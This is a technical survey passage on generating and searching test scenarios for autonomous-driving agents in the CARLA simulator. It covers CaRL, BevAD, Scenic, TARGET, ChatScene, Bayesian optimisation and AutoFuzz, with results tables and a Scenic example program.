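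This reason applies better to Leaderboard 2.0 as a whole than to the published agent, CaRL. CaRL trained on only the seven scenario types in Longest6 v2, which the team had converted from a benchmark for the first Leaderboard. Scenarios with opening doors and emergency vehicles came later. A learned generator might therefore have covered much of what CaRL needed, though the team would still have had to run it at very large scale.

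### How well CaRL drove

CaRL scored 64 points on Longest6 v2, 2 more than PlanT, the best imitation agent in the comparison, and 9 fewer than the rule-based PDM-Lite. It had about one-seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach and almost none with pedestrians. It completed 82% of the route distance on average, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite, partly because it often missed highway exits.

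Increasing the training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger batches, raised the score from 31 to 64. The longer run took a week on a single server with eight graphics processors. It required a large supply of routes, but the result doesn't show how much the generated scenarios themselves helped, because Jaeger and colleagues never trained a comparable agent on the hand-made set alone.

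The original version of Roach scored badly in other researchers' tests with dangerous scenarios because its training had included none. Jaeger and colleagues retrained it with such scenarios and it still scored only 22, so including them in the training data is not enough. The reward, the training settings and the amount of data also matter.

CaRL also trained in all six towns that Longest6 v2 uses for evaluation. The benchmark allows this, but the score is weak evidence of how the agent would drive in a new town.

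### Listing every place where a scenario fits

Holtz and colleagues' generator starts with a scenario type, finds all the places that suit it, and builds a short route through one of them. The CaRL script instead makes a route first and then looks for scenarios that fit along it.

The generator searches for scenario locations in two stages. Each scenario type belongs to one of three location classes: intersection, no intersection or highway ramp. The generator goes through all of CARLA's maps and lists every possible trigger point (the place on the route where the scenario begins) in the right class.

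It then narrows the list with conditions specific to the scenario. At intersections, it looks at traffic lights, stop signs, permitted turns, bicycle lanes and pedestrian crossings. Away from intersections, it counts the neighbouring lanes in each direction and checks for a parking lane or a shoulder. For ramps, it separates entrances from exits. Three of the scenarios show how specific the conditions are:

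| Scenario | Location class | What the road must have |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a signalised junction | Intersection | Traffic lights and a left exit from the ego vehicle's lane |
| Parked car opens its door on a two-way road | No intersection | A parking lane on the right and an oncoming lane next to the ego vehicle |
| Accident blocks the way | No intersection | A shoulder on the right and a lane on the left going the same way |

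The generator searches the lane network backwards from the chosen trigger point for the route's start and forwards for its end, avoiding any other intersections. It draws both distances at random from a range specified for that scenario type, because if a pedestrian always stepped out 50 metres into the route, an agent could learn to brake at that point without looking for one.

Finally, the generator sets up one of CARLA's existing behaviour scripts at the trigger point and draws its parameters from further intervals. In a merging scenario, for example, it varies the gaps between cars in the traffic. Sampling from intervals adds variety because it can produce values absent from the hand-made set, but the person who sets the intervals has to judge which values keep the scenario solvable.

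The paper's supplement gives the number of unique combinations of route and scenario as more than 100,000, while the main text says more than a million. Either figure is far more than the team could use, because recording camera data for every run takes a lot of resources. They sampled 8,000 combinations, spread evenly over the scenario types.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a simpler program based on the same idea. CARLA's autopilot picks a direction at random at intersections, so turns were under-represented in the recordings. The program checks which manoeuvres are possible from every spawn point on the map, so the number of turns no longer depends on the autopilot's choices.

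### What the wider data did for imitation agents

Holtz and colleagues trained two versions of BevAD, an imitation agent with six cameras. BevAD-S learned from the existing short routes used for SimLingo, and BevAD-M from those plus the 8,000 generated ones. PDM-Lite was the expert for both. Their Bench2Drive results, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Measure | BevAD-S | BevAD-M |
|---|---|---|
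| Driving score | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| Success rate, all routes | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| Merging | 55.8% | 71.7% |
| Overtaking | 53.3% | 74.1% |
| Emergency braking | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| Giving way | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 75.4% |

The success rate rose by 17 points, far more than the spread of 2 or 3 points between seeds, so seed variation does not explain the gain. The giving-way category improved most. BevAD-M learned to let an ambulance past on a highway by merging into slower traffic, which BevAD-S could not do. However, this category seems to contain only about ten routes, because every agent with a single reported result scored a multiple of 10%. With ten routes and three seeds, the number of successful runs would have risen from 14 to 23 out of 30.

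It is less clear why the extra data helped. BevAD-M's training data was both larger and more varied, and the team didn't train a third version on an equal amount of extra driving from the old routes. The generator also covers every CARLA town, so BevAD-M may have done better partly because it trained on more of the places where Bench2Drive tests agents.

The benefit also depended on the type of planner. Holtz and colleagues trained two types on five nested datasets, from about 1,000 to 16,000 episodes. One predicts a single plan directly. The other, a diffusion planner, refines random noise into a plan step by step, so it can represent several reasonable choices without averaging them. The single-plan planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 episodes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate with each doubling of the data. A team using only the single-plan planner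 might have concluded that more scenarios were hardly worth collecting.

More data didn't remove all the shortcuts. BevAD-M ran red lights in 19% of its unsuccessful runs. In one example, the agent waited for pedestrians to cross and then drove through the red light, as if the pedestrians had been its only reason to stop.

### Faults in the generated scenarios

Jaeger and colleagues say that their rejection tests are imperfect and that some of the generated routes and scenarios are faulty. A scenario that passes every check can still crash the simulator. CARLA crashed more often with the generated scenarios, and with more than 100 simulators running, the restarts roughly doubled the training time.

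A few bad scenarios among millions of good samples probably do little harm in training, but in a test each one can count as a failure that the policy had no way to avoid. Testers can partly guard against this by first running a strong privileged agent, such as PDM-Lite, through every scenario. If the agent gets through safely, the scenario is solvable, but a crash doesn't prove it unsolvable, because a better driver might have avoided it.

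The CaRL script also produces too many scenarios of types that fit in many places, as the team acknowledges. It makes this worse by trying another type after a failure. In the earlier example of an even choice between braking and red-light tests, rejection alone left the red-light type with about 5% of the set. Under the CaRL script it would get only about 3%, because a braking scenario usually replaces a red-light one that doesn't fit. Holtz and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of scenarios per type in advance.

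Both generators only choose where to run CARLA's existing scripts and with what parameter values, so they can't produce a type of danger that nobody has scripted. The scripted drivers can also be unrealistic. In one of CaRL's typical crashes, a car runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL from behind. CaRL tries to get out of the way but accelerates too slowly. The other car doesn't react to CaRL at all, whereas a human driver who ran the light might have braked.

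### Use as random baselines

Neither generator searches for failures, because crashes don't influence which scenario comes next. Their scenarios also follow the road map and mostly run as intended, so both generators are suitable random baselines for an adversarial search. If a search finds more crashes than one of these baselines, the difference comes from more than placing cars in impossible positions.

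For a fair comparison, the search and the CaRL script have to use the same parameter ranges and mix of scenario types. Otherwise the search could beat the script just by running more of the hard types that the script rarely places, without learning anything about the policy's weaknesses. An even mix, like the one Holtz and colleagues use, prevents this.

Testers would also have to keep some places out of training, since a policy trained on a generator's output has already encountered the same kind of scenario. Both teams evaluated their agents on existing benchmarks and have not measured how often random scenarios from their own generators make an agent fail.

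## Writing constraints into scenario programs: Scenic, TARGET and ChatScene

The CaRL script and the generator built by Holtz and colleagues both use a fixed list of scenario types. To add a new type, a tester has to write code that specifies where it can happen, who takes part and which details may vary. Scenic is a programming language made for this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, *Scenic*, 2020). Each run draws one scene at random, which fixes the position, heading and other properties of every object. The program also specifies how the other road users behave once the simulation starts.

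Writing such programs takes time and some programming knowledge, so researchers have tried to produce tests from ordinary text. TARGET converts written traffic rules into CARLA tests, and ChatScene converts short descriptions of dangerous situations into Scenic programs.

### A pedestrian behind a parked car

In the following program, written in the syntax of Scenic 3, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car in CARLA's Town05:

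```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town05'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

behavior StepOut(gap, speed):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    while True:
        take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

kerbLanes = [g.lanes[0] for g in network.laneGroups if g._sidewalk is not None]
lane = Uniform(*kerbLanes)
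spot = new OrientedPoint on lane.centerline

ego = new Car following roadDirection from spot for Range(-60, -40)
parked = new Car right of spot by 2, with regionContainedIn None
ped = new Pedestrian ahead of parked by 1,
    facing 90 deg relative to spot,
    with regionContainedIn None,
    with behavior StepOut(Range(15, 30), Range(1, 2))

require (distance from spot to intersection) > 70
```

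The program first chooses a lane from `kerbLanes`, which lists the lane nearest the kerb wherever the road has a pavement. This keeps the pedestrian away from motorways. `Uniform` gives each lane the same probability regardless of length, so the program over-samples short lanes.

The variable `spot` is a random point on the lane's centre line, oriented in the lane's direction. Scenic places everything else relative to it, so the program contains no coordinates. The ego vehicle starts 40 to 60 metres back along the road, even if the road bends. The parked car stands on the right, with its left side 2 metres from the centre of the lane. Scenic uses the car's width to position its centre, so a van leaves the same gap as a small car. The pedestrian stands 1 metre in front of the parked car, facing the road. The setting `regionContainedIn None` allows the parked car and the pedestrian to be outside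 the areas where Scenic normally keeps them.

The pedestrian waits until the ego vehicle is within a random distance of 15 to 30 metres, then walks into the road at 1 to 2 metres per second. The program gives the ego vehicle no behaviour because the policy under test drives it. The last line discards any scene in which `spot` is within 70 metres of an intersection.

None of this guarantees that the car has time to stop. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 30 km/h needs 8.5 metres to stop, which every draw allows, but a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres, and many draws leave less. The tester has to exclude those draws, for example by starting the range at 30 metres instead of 15.

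### Rejection and pruning

Scenic enforces requirements by rejection sampling, discarding the whole scene if any one fails. It adds some requirements automatically. In the 2020 version, objects had to lie inside the map, could not overlap, and had to be visible from the ego vehicle unless the program switched this off. Scenic checks the program's objects only against each other and the map, so CARLA can still fail to spawn a parked car that would overlap a lamp post.

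A program can also require that a condition hold at every time step of the run, or at some point before the end. Scenic can check these requirements only by simulating, so each rejection wastes part of a simulation, not just a fraction of a second.

The hidden pedestrian needs a requirement of this kind. Older versions of Scenic ignored obstacles when checking visibility, so a pedestrian directly behind a car counted as visible. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) explains that Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object and stops them at anything in between. The paper's example keeps a crossing car hidden behind buildings until it is within 75 metres, though the example runs in Webots rather than CARLA. The matching line for the pedestrian would be `require (not ego can see ped) until (distance to ped) < 25`. A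 tall pedestrian whose head shows above a low car would fail this test, so the tester might have to park a van there instead.

Rejection can take many draws, so Scenic first removes parts of the map where the scene cannot work. Fremont and colleagues describe four ways of doing this:

- If a car must fit inside a region, its centre cannot be closer to the edge than half the car's width. For a car 1.8 metres wide on a 7-metre road, this leaves a strip of 5.2 metres and removes 26% of the area.
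- If two cars must face each other at a certain angle within a certain distance, Scenic keeps only stretches of road that have another stretch with a suitable direction nearby.
- If the scene needs a minimum width, such as three cars side by side, Scenic cuts narrow roads down to the parts close enough to another road to fit it.
- If a car must reach a place within time *T* and cannot go faster than *S*, it has to start within *S × T* of that place. A car that must run a red light within 5 seconds, at no more than 12 metres per second, has to start within 60 metres of the junction.

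Pruning removes only positions that Scenic would have rejected anyway, so it does not change the distribution, whereas moving bad points to the nearest lane would.

Pruning cut the number of draws by a factor of 3 or more in some of the experiments by Fremont and colleagues. All the reasonable scenarios they tried needed a few hundred draws at most, which took a few seconds. Pruning saves little compared with Scenic's defaults, which place a car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there, unless the program specifies otherwise. These defaults alone avoid nearly all the waste of unconstrained sampling. If the requirements contradict each other, neither pruning nor the defaults can help, and the sampler may keep drawing forever.

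The constraints also depend on an accurate map. For Scenic's experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the team had to reconstruct the roads from a picture of the game world. Some cars ended up on pavements and central reservations, and the team removed those images by hand. CARLA's OpenDRIVE files avoid most of these problems, although TARGET later ran into errors in CARLA's lane markings.

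Scenic's `do choose` command can also pick a whole scenario at random, but only from those that fit the current location. If the options are a red-light runner, a jaywalker and a car parked on the shoulder, and the road has no shoulder, Scenic picks each of the first two half the time. The mix of tests therefore depends on the map, as it does with the CaRL script.

### A Scenic test in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues tried Scenic on an example agent that comes with CARLA. The agent follows hand-written rules and has no perception system. It had to turn right at an intersection while a crossing car ran a red light. The Scenic program varied the intersection, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second) and the distance between the two cars when the agent's light turned green (10 to 20 metres). A companion tool, VerifAI, checked whether the cars stayed more than 5 metres apart.

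The agent broke this rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs in Town05 and 17% of 2,000 in Town03. The timing of the light mattered most. The agent also did badly at intersections with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars often merged into the same lane at once. The same program ran on both maps, which would have been hard with fixed coordinates.

The 5-metre rule is strict, since two cars in neighbouring lanes can safely pass closer than that. The percentages therefore measure near approaches, not crashes.

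Some people who know about traffic can't write Scenic. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) offers them a graphical tool for CARLA. The tool places possible starting points at equal intervals along the lanes, so longer lanes get more of them.

### TARGET: from a traffic rule to a road

Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *TARGET*, begin with written traffic rules. They took 98 from the Texas Driver Handbook and had GPT-4 convert each one into a short structured description with four parts:

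- the weather and time of day
- the type of road, its markings and its signs
- the ego vehicle and other actors, with their positions and behaviour
- the correct response, such as yielding or keeping to the lane

One rule requires a driver whose street ends at an intersection to stop and yield to traffic on the through street. Its description would include the intersection, the ego vehicle approaching it, a car on the through street, and "yield" as the correct response.

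GPT-4 first drafts the description, then checks it against the rule and corrects it. Finally, it replaces its wording with the closest term from a fixed list, for example "go forward" for "go straight". Its first drafts completely matched the correct descriptions the team had written by hand for 71 of the 98 rules. The self-check raised this to 73, and the fixed list raised it to 90. GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 each matched about 30.

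TARGET then searches the map for a place that fits:

1. Join neighbouring waypoints into short routes, and record the signs, markings and junctions on each.
2. Keep the routes with the road features in the description.
3. Among these, find a route on which the ego vehicle can make the required manoeuvre.
4. Look nearby for routes for the other actors, such as one that crosses the ego vehicle's path. If there are none, try another ego route.
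5. Start the ego vehicle one route earlier, so that it arrives at a steady speed.

If no combination works, TARGET reports that the scenario does not fit on that map. CARLA's maps had too few signs for many of the rules, so the team added signs and railway tracks. They could then test 54 of the 98 rules, more than twice as many as before, and they produced 217 scenarios on eight maps.

About 90% of the scenarios ran normally, 7% failed with compile errors, and 3% failed with runtime errors. Some cars started under the ground because CARLA gave the wrong height for a waypoint, and others did not appear because something was already in their place.

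TARGET's scenarios did not always match their rules, even when they ran normally. Software engineering students watched videos of 75 scenarios and judged 50 to be at least a partial match, with no votes for a mismatch, including 23 they judged a complete match. One reason for the doubts was that CARLA labels most broken lane markings as solid, so TARGET sometimes placed a test about solid lines on a road with broken ones.

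### What TARGET found

TARGET tested four driving systems on the 217 scenarios. Auto is a rule-based privileged agent. MMFN and LAV are imitation agents that did well on the CARLA Leaderboard, and Autoware is a large open-source system for real vehicles.

| Problem | Auto | MMFN | LAV | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 104 | 119 | 69 | 95 |
| Collisions | 14 | 70 | 2 | 112 |
| Timeouts | 45 | 23 | 70 | 27 |

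Auto, MMFN and Autoware often failed to give way, stop at stop signs or leave more space in bad weather. Auto reads the true positions of other vehicles, so its 104 violations cannot come from poor perception. LAV had the fewest violations and collisions and would have scored well on a test that counted only crashes, but this was partly because it often stopped at empty intersections and ran out of time.

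Deng and colleagues traced MMFN's crashes to a localisation fault, which MMFN's developers confirmed. The system sometimes placed the car at an intersection when it was elsewhere, so the car drove into the roadside. Autoware had trouble detecting stationary or slow vehicles, and an existing bug report described a similar problem.

These tests are reasonably fair, because most of them require only ordinary legal driving and define the correct response in advance. It is less clear how much the traffic rules helped to find the failures. A car that misjudges its own position might hit the roadside on any route, and the team did not compare TARGET with random routes on the same maps. TARGET does not use the results of a test to search for harder versions of it.

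### ChatScene: retrieving pieces of a program

*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses a language model to invent dangerous situations, which it turns into Scenic programs. Language models at the time often wrote Scenic code that did not compile or used functions that did not exist, because they had been trained on few examples of the language. ChatScene therefore assembles each program from pieces of code that people have already checked.

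The team split example programs into three kinds of snippet: the behaviour of the other road user, the shape of the road, and the starting position relative to the ego vehicle. GPT-4 wrote more snippets, which the team corrected by hand. To make a scenario, ChatScene goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 describes a dangerous situation, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly on a straight road.
2. It splits the description into behaviour, road and starting position.
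3. A text-matching model, Sentence-T5, converts each part into a list of numbers, and ChatScene retrieves the snippet with the most similar list.
4. ChatScene joins the snippets into one program and runs it in CARLA, with random values for speeds and distances.
5. It records which values led to collisions and narrows the ranges around them.

If the colliding values have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the new range is

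[μ − σ, μ + σ]

For example, if the car's speed in the collision runs averaged 7 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1.5, the next runs would use speeds from 5.5 to 8.5. The rule is crude because even if speed made no difference and the collisions were spread evenly from 0 to 10, it would still cut the range to about 2.1 to 7.9.

ChatScene ran 50 simulations for each description and route, updating the ranges after every 10. From each set of 50, it kept the two collisions with the worst overall driving scores. With eight basic traffic situations, five descriptions of each and ten routes, this came to 20,000 simulations and 800 selected scenes.

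### ChatScene's collision rates

ChatScene tested its scenes on SafeBench, a platform for testing agents in CARLA, using three reinforcement learning agents trained with SAC, PPO and TD3. It compared the scenes with those from four other methods. Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim alter the starting positions or paths of other road users, while Carla Scenario Generator and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization rely more on traffic rules and physical limits.

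The last column of the table gives the collision rate of an SAC agent after retraining on scenes from each method. Zhang and colleagues retrained the agent on eight of the ten routes and tested it on the other two, using scenes from all five methods. Before retraining, the agent crashed in 55.9% of those test scenes.

| Method | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average | SAC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
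| Learning-to-Collide | 64.2% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 58.4% | 21.0% |
| AdvSim | 59.9% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 58.6% | 21.6% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 72.5% | 57.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81.4% | 31.0% | 75.6% | 62.7% | 13.5% |
| ChatScene | 82.5% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 4.3% |

ChatScene had the highest average collision rate, about 15 percentage points above the best rival, but against SAC it led Adversarial Trajectory Optimization by only about one point. Most of its advantage came from tests against PPO, which avoided collisions in most of Adversarial Trajectory Optimization's scenes. ChatScene's scenes also varied more. The other road user's path differed by an average of 4.6 metres between two scenes of the same scenario, compared with 1.7 metres for the next best method.

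The 83.1% was measured on the 4% of simulations that ChatScene kept, which were chosen because an SAC agent had crashed in them, so it is not the share of ChatScene's programs that cause crashes. The rival methods also used an SAC agent to pick their hardest scenes, but ChatScene does not report how many scenes they chose from. It also does not compare its results with those from the same Scenic programs sampled from their original ranges. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of narrowing the ranges from the effect of better descriptions or stricter selection.

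The agents were also easy to attack because each received only four kinds of information: the distance to the next waypoint, its forward speed, its turning speed and a signal for vehicles ahead. An agent like this may have no warning of a car coming from the side, so it could crash at a crossing where an agent with cameras might easily have avoided the collision.

The drop from 55.9% to 4.3% suggests that many of the scenes were avoidable. But with longer training, the agent learned to stop. The team therefore reported the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, since the danger usually came after that point. A car could still pass 30% and stop permanently soon afterwards. The agent's overall score rose from 0.632 to 0.905, but it combines ten measures and does not show how far the cars drove.

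### Does plausible text make a fair test?

Even when a scenario's description sounds sensible, the code generated from it may not run, or may show something else. ChatScene's search always returns the closest snippet it has, so a description with no good match can still produce a working program for a different situation.

How often the code runs depends heavily on the model. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that 87.31% of its generated scenarios were executable with ChatGPT-4.0, compared with 20.21% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 5.47% for Yi-34B-Chat. Human experts came close to 100%, but they could debug and retry without limit. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write Scenic, notes that far more programs compile than produce a valid CARLA simulation. It also found that ChatScene's published programs use Scenic 2 syntax, which causes problems with the current version of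 Scenic. Today's models are much better at programming than the ones tested, so failure rates are probably lower now.

Even with better code, a test can be unfair, because a short description usually leaves out the numbers that determine fairness. One of the examples that the ChatScene team gave GPT-4 describes a cyclist who sprints out from behind a bus stop and stops in front of the ego vehicle. The code allows the cyclist to set off when the ego vehicle is anywhere from 0 to 15 metres away. At 30 km/h, the vehicle could not brake in time over more than half of that range, and at 50 km/h it could not brake in time at any distance in the range. The same description therefore covers both fair and impossible tests, and a search that rewards collisions will tend to move toward the impossible ones. ChatScene does not check whether a crash was avoidable or who caused it.

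*LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) uses a language model to write CARLA scripts for cyclist, side-on and rear-end collisions. A script counts as successful if it runs without errors and produces the intended type of collision. This is reasonable for making crash videos, but a script that drives another car into the back of a waiting ego vehicle would also count as successful.

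Basing a scenario on real events makes it more believable. The ScenicRules benchmark includes 27 near-accident programs based on crash reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model turns the written reports into Scenic code, which the developers warn may need manual correction. For another 300, more ordinary scenarios, a conventional program builds the code from a structured list of road users, manoeuvres and relative positions. Neither method guarantees that the ego vehicle can avoid a crash, since a report may describe one that a single driver could not have prevented.

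*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking whether a scenario is solvable. The system generates a scenario from text, trains another vehicle to threaten the ego vehicle, and then trains the ego vehicle to avoid that vehicle. It adds the successful escapes to its library, so those scenarios have at least one known solution. The experiments used a modified version of highway-env, a much simpler simulator than CARLA, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with CARLA's physics and sensors.

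## Searching scenario parameters: Bayesian optimisation, AutoFuzz and ANTI-CARLA

ChatScene uses early crashes to choose later speeds and distances, but only by narrowing each range around its average value in those crashes. More careful search methods also start from a template that fixes the location and the types of road user. Each scenario is then a list of numbers, such as speeds, distances and the amount of rain, and the method searches for values that make the driving policy fail. Simulating one scenario often takes more than half a minute, so a tester can run hundreds or thousands of them but not millions.

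### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the highest value of a function that is slow to evaluate. In driving tests, f(x) is the danger of scenario *x*, measured for example by how close the ego vehicle came to a pedestrian. Nobody has a formula for f(x), so the only way to learn its value is to run the scenario.

After a few random runs, the method fits a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of f(x) that is usually a Gaussian process. For any untested scenario, the model gives a predicted danger μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores so far, with most of the weight on similar scenarios. The uncertainty is small near scenarios the tester has already run and grows with distance from them.

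An acquisition function then combines the two numbers to choose the next test. A common one is the upper confidence bound:

x_next = argmax [ μ(x) + √β × σ(x) ]

The constant β sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, and the only parameter is the distance at which a pedestrian steps out. At 16 metres, close to several earlier runs, the model predicts a danger of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 28 metres, where there have been no runs, it predicts 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Each distance's score is its predicted danger plus √β standard deviations. With β = 1, the scores are 0.75 and 0.70, so the next test is at 16 metres. With β = 4, they are 0.80 and 1.00, so the next test is at 28 metres. The tester simulates the chosen scenario, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats.

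Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek applied Bayesian optimisation to CARLA in 2019, in *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*. They were motivated by the amount of road testing needed to show with statistical confidence that a car is safe, which could be hundreds of millions of miles. Their search measured danger by the straight-line distance between road users. They then added the scenarios they found to the driving policy's training and reported that it drove more safely.

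All three also appear on a patent, *Iterative generation of adversarial scenarios* (Shkurti, Dudek and colleagues, 2021). It describes a loop that changes a scenario's parameters based on the agent's past results until the agent's performance falls below a threshold. The agent then trains on the new scenario, and the search can start again.

Bayesian optimisation is still in use. *D4+* (2025) combines it with Scenic to look for dangerous manoeuvres in CARLA. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2026) use it to time a pedestrian's encounter with the car. They warn that many adversarial tests put difficulty before realism, and that the exaggerated behaviour in these tests may lead to overly cautious driving systems.

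The method searches for the worst scenario, so a long search may return dozens of versions of one crash. This is a drawback for a tester, who learns about only one fault, but it matters less in training, where all the versions may be useful data.

### AutoFuzz: keeping the scenarios valid

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a program designed to find as many different failures as possible. Fuzzing tests software by making many changes to its input and watching for errors, and AutoFuzz applies this method to driving scenarios. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray argue that Bayesian optimisation performs poorly with many parameters, and their main CARLA templates have 26 or more.

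In one template, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction behind a car that slows down, and a pedestrian is nearby. The ego vehicle's start and destination are fixed. These are some of the numbers that the search can change:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position | Up to 10 metres from the template's centre along each axis |
| Pedestrian's heading | Any direction |
| Distance from the ego vehicle at which the pedestrian starts walking | 10 to 50 metres |
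| Pedestrian's speed | 0 to 4 metres per second |
| Leading car's speed at first | 2 to 5 metres per second |
| Leading car's speed after it slows | 0 to 2 metres per second |
| Weather and lighting | 15 presets |

AutoFuzz takes the list of possible parameters from CARLA's programming interface. For example, a script that creates a pedestrian has to supply a model, a location and a direction, so AutoFuzz's description of a pedestrian has a field for each. The team calls this format a grammar because it determines which descriptions are well formed. The tester gives every field a range and can add linear constraints, such as one car's speed being at most half of another's:

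v₁ − 0.5 × v₂ ≤ 0

AutoFuzz enforces these constraints by rejection sampling and stops with an error after a set number of attempts. It also uses CARLA's map to move positions to nearby waypoints.

The grammar guarantees that a scenario fits the template and that CARLA can interpret it, but not that the ego vehicle can avoid a crash. The ranges in the right-turn template probably give the vehicle enough room to stop. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 5 metres per second needs about 4 metres to stop, and the pedestrian starts walking when the car is at least 10 metres away.

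To keep the tests fair, Zhong and colleagues also checked that each agent could finish the route without other traffic. For agents in CARLA, they counted a collision only if it happened within view of the front camera and the agent had not stopped to avoid it. This excludes most cases where another car hits the ego vehicle from behind. They also reviewed a set of the collisions by hand and judged that correct driving would have avoided them.

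### A neural network that picks the next tests

AutoFuzz scores near misses as well as violations, because pass-or-fail results give a search little guidance when violations are rare. For collisions, the score combines the speed at impact, the smallest distance to another object and how close that object was to the centre of the camera's view. For leaving the lane or the road, it combines the distance to the nearest oncoming lane, the distance to the nearest undrivable ground and the deviation from the planned path.

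The search proceeds in generations of about 50 scenarios. After 500 runs to collect starting data, each generation goes through these steps:

1. Pair up earlier scenarios at random and choose the more dangerous of each pair as a parent.
2. Mix the numbers of two parents to make new scenarios, then change some values at random.
3. Discard any new scenario that is too similar to one that has already caused a violation.
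4. Train a small neural network on all the runs so far to predict whether a scenario will cause a violation. Rank the new scenarios by this prediction and keep the best.
5. Adjust the scenarios about which the network is less confident, so that its predicted chance of a violation rises.
6. Simulate the results and add them to the data.

Steps 1 to 3 are an ordinary genetic algorithm with a filter for duplicates. In step 5, AutoFuzz calculates how the network's prediction f(x) responds to each number in the scenario and moves the scenario a small step in the direction that raises it:

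x ← x + λ × ∂f/∂x

AutoFuzz repeats this step up to 255 times. If a step would break one of the linear constraints, AutoFuzz uses a regression to find a nearby step that satisfies them. The derivative comes from the small network, so AutoFuzz doesn't require information about CARLA's physics or the agent's inner workings.

All this planning is cheap. Preparing a whole generation takes about 10 seconds, while simulating just one scenario takes about 40.

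One crash shows why the search needs to try neighbouring values. When the leading car drove at 3 metres per second, it blocked the ego vehicle's view of the pedestrian until late, and the ego vehicle hit the pedestrian. When the leading car drove at 4 metres per second, the ego vehicle detected the pedestrian earlier and braked. When the leading car drove at 2 metres per second, the ego vehicle detected the pedestrian late but was moving slowly enough to stop. The ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by braking when the pedestrian first came into view. AV-Fuzzer, an older search program, missed this crash because it kept finding another one, in which the ego vehicle hit the leading car.

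### Which violations count as different

AutoFuzz treats two violations of the same kind as distinct if enough of their fields differ. One threshold sets the share of fields that must differ, and another sets how far apart two values must be to count as different, as a share of the field's range. The paper's text gives the defaults as 10% and 50%, but its table of alternative settings lists the two thresholds in the opposite order.

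The order makes a large difference. If 10% of the 26 fields have to differ, three are enough. Two otherwise identical crashes would count separately if the other car had a different colour and model and the pedestrian was a child instead of an adult. If half the fields have to differ, the crashes must differ in 13 fields, although a difference of a tenth of the range is enough for a numerical field to count.

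Neither rule depends on why the agent failed. Zhong and colleagues would prefer to count causes, such as a pedestrian detected too late, but they treat the agent as a black box, and there is no general method for tracing a crash to one fault. AutoFuzz therefore counts different scenarios, which may far outnumber the underlying faults.

### AutoFuzz against Learning by Cheating

The main test subject was the original Learning by Cheating agent, which drives from camera images and was trained with the two-stage method described earlier. The team also tested two rule-based privileged agents, one of which had collected the training data for Learning by Cheating.

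AutoFuzz ran 700 simulations per agent with the right-turn template and found 575 distinct violations by Learning by Cheating, 80 by one rule-based agent and 70 by the other. Learning by Cheating failed in about four runs out of five, far more often than the program it had learned to drive from. Poor perception probably explains much of the gap, since both rule-based agents are privileged.

Zhong and colleagues ran longer searches on four templates and repeated every search six times. Each search used 1,200 simulations, including the starting data. The average number of distinct violations ranged from 147 collisions while changing lane to 672 departures from the lane or road while turning left at a T-junction without lights. AutoFuzz found roughly 10% to 40% more violations than the best rival method in each template.

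Some competing methods found many duplicate violations. Only 10% to 24% of AV-Fuzzer's violations were distinct, compared with at least 97% of AutoFuzz's. For a fairer comparison, the AutoFuzz team added a duplicate filter and a regularly updated neural network to an older genetic search. At least 96% of the violations found by this modified search were distinct, but AutoFuzz still found more distinct violations.

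The four-template comparison did not include plain random sampling. The team compared AutoFuzz with random sampling in only one template, where the ego vehicle crosses a junction without traffic lights, and AutoFuzz found more violations. It also beat versions of itself without the gradient step or the neural network, so both parts seem to help. But random sampling would also find many failures in an agent that crashes this easily, so a total in the hundreds is weak evidence of the search's quality.

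AutoFuzz also worked on Apollo, a large driving system for real vehicles, in another simulator, SVL. It found 76 distinct collisions in 240 runs, against 51 for the best competing method. In one collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian too late. In another, it tracked an oncoming truck reliably but planned its own speed badly.

The team then tried to repair Learning by Cheating. For each of four templates, they took 200 scenarios that had made the agent crash and set half aside for testing. They had one of the rule-based agents drive the other half, then briefly trained Learning by Cheating on camera images from the runs that the rule-based agent completed safely.

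| Template | Crash scenarios that the teacher completed, out of 100 | Held-out crash scenarios that the retrained agent completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 |
| Turning left at a junction without lights | 47 | 76 |
| Crossing a junction without lights | 91 | 100 |
| Changing lane | 64 | 75 |

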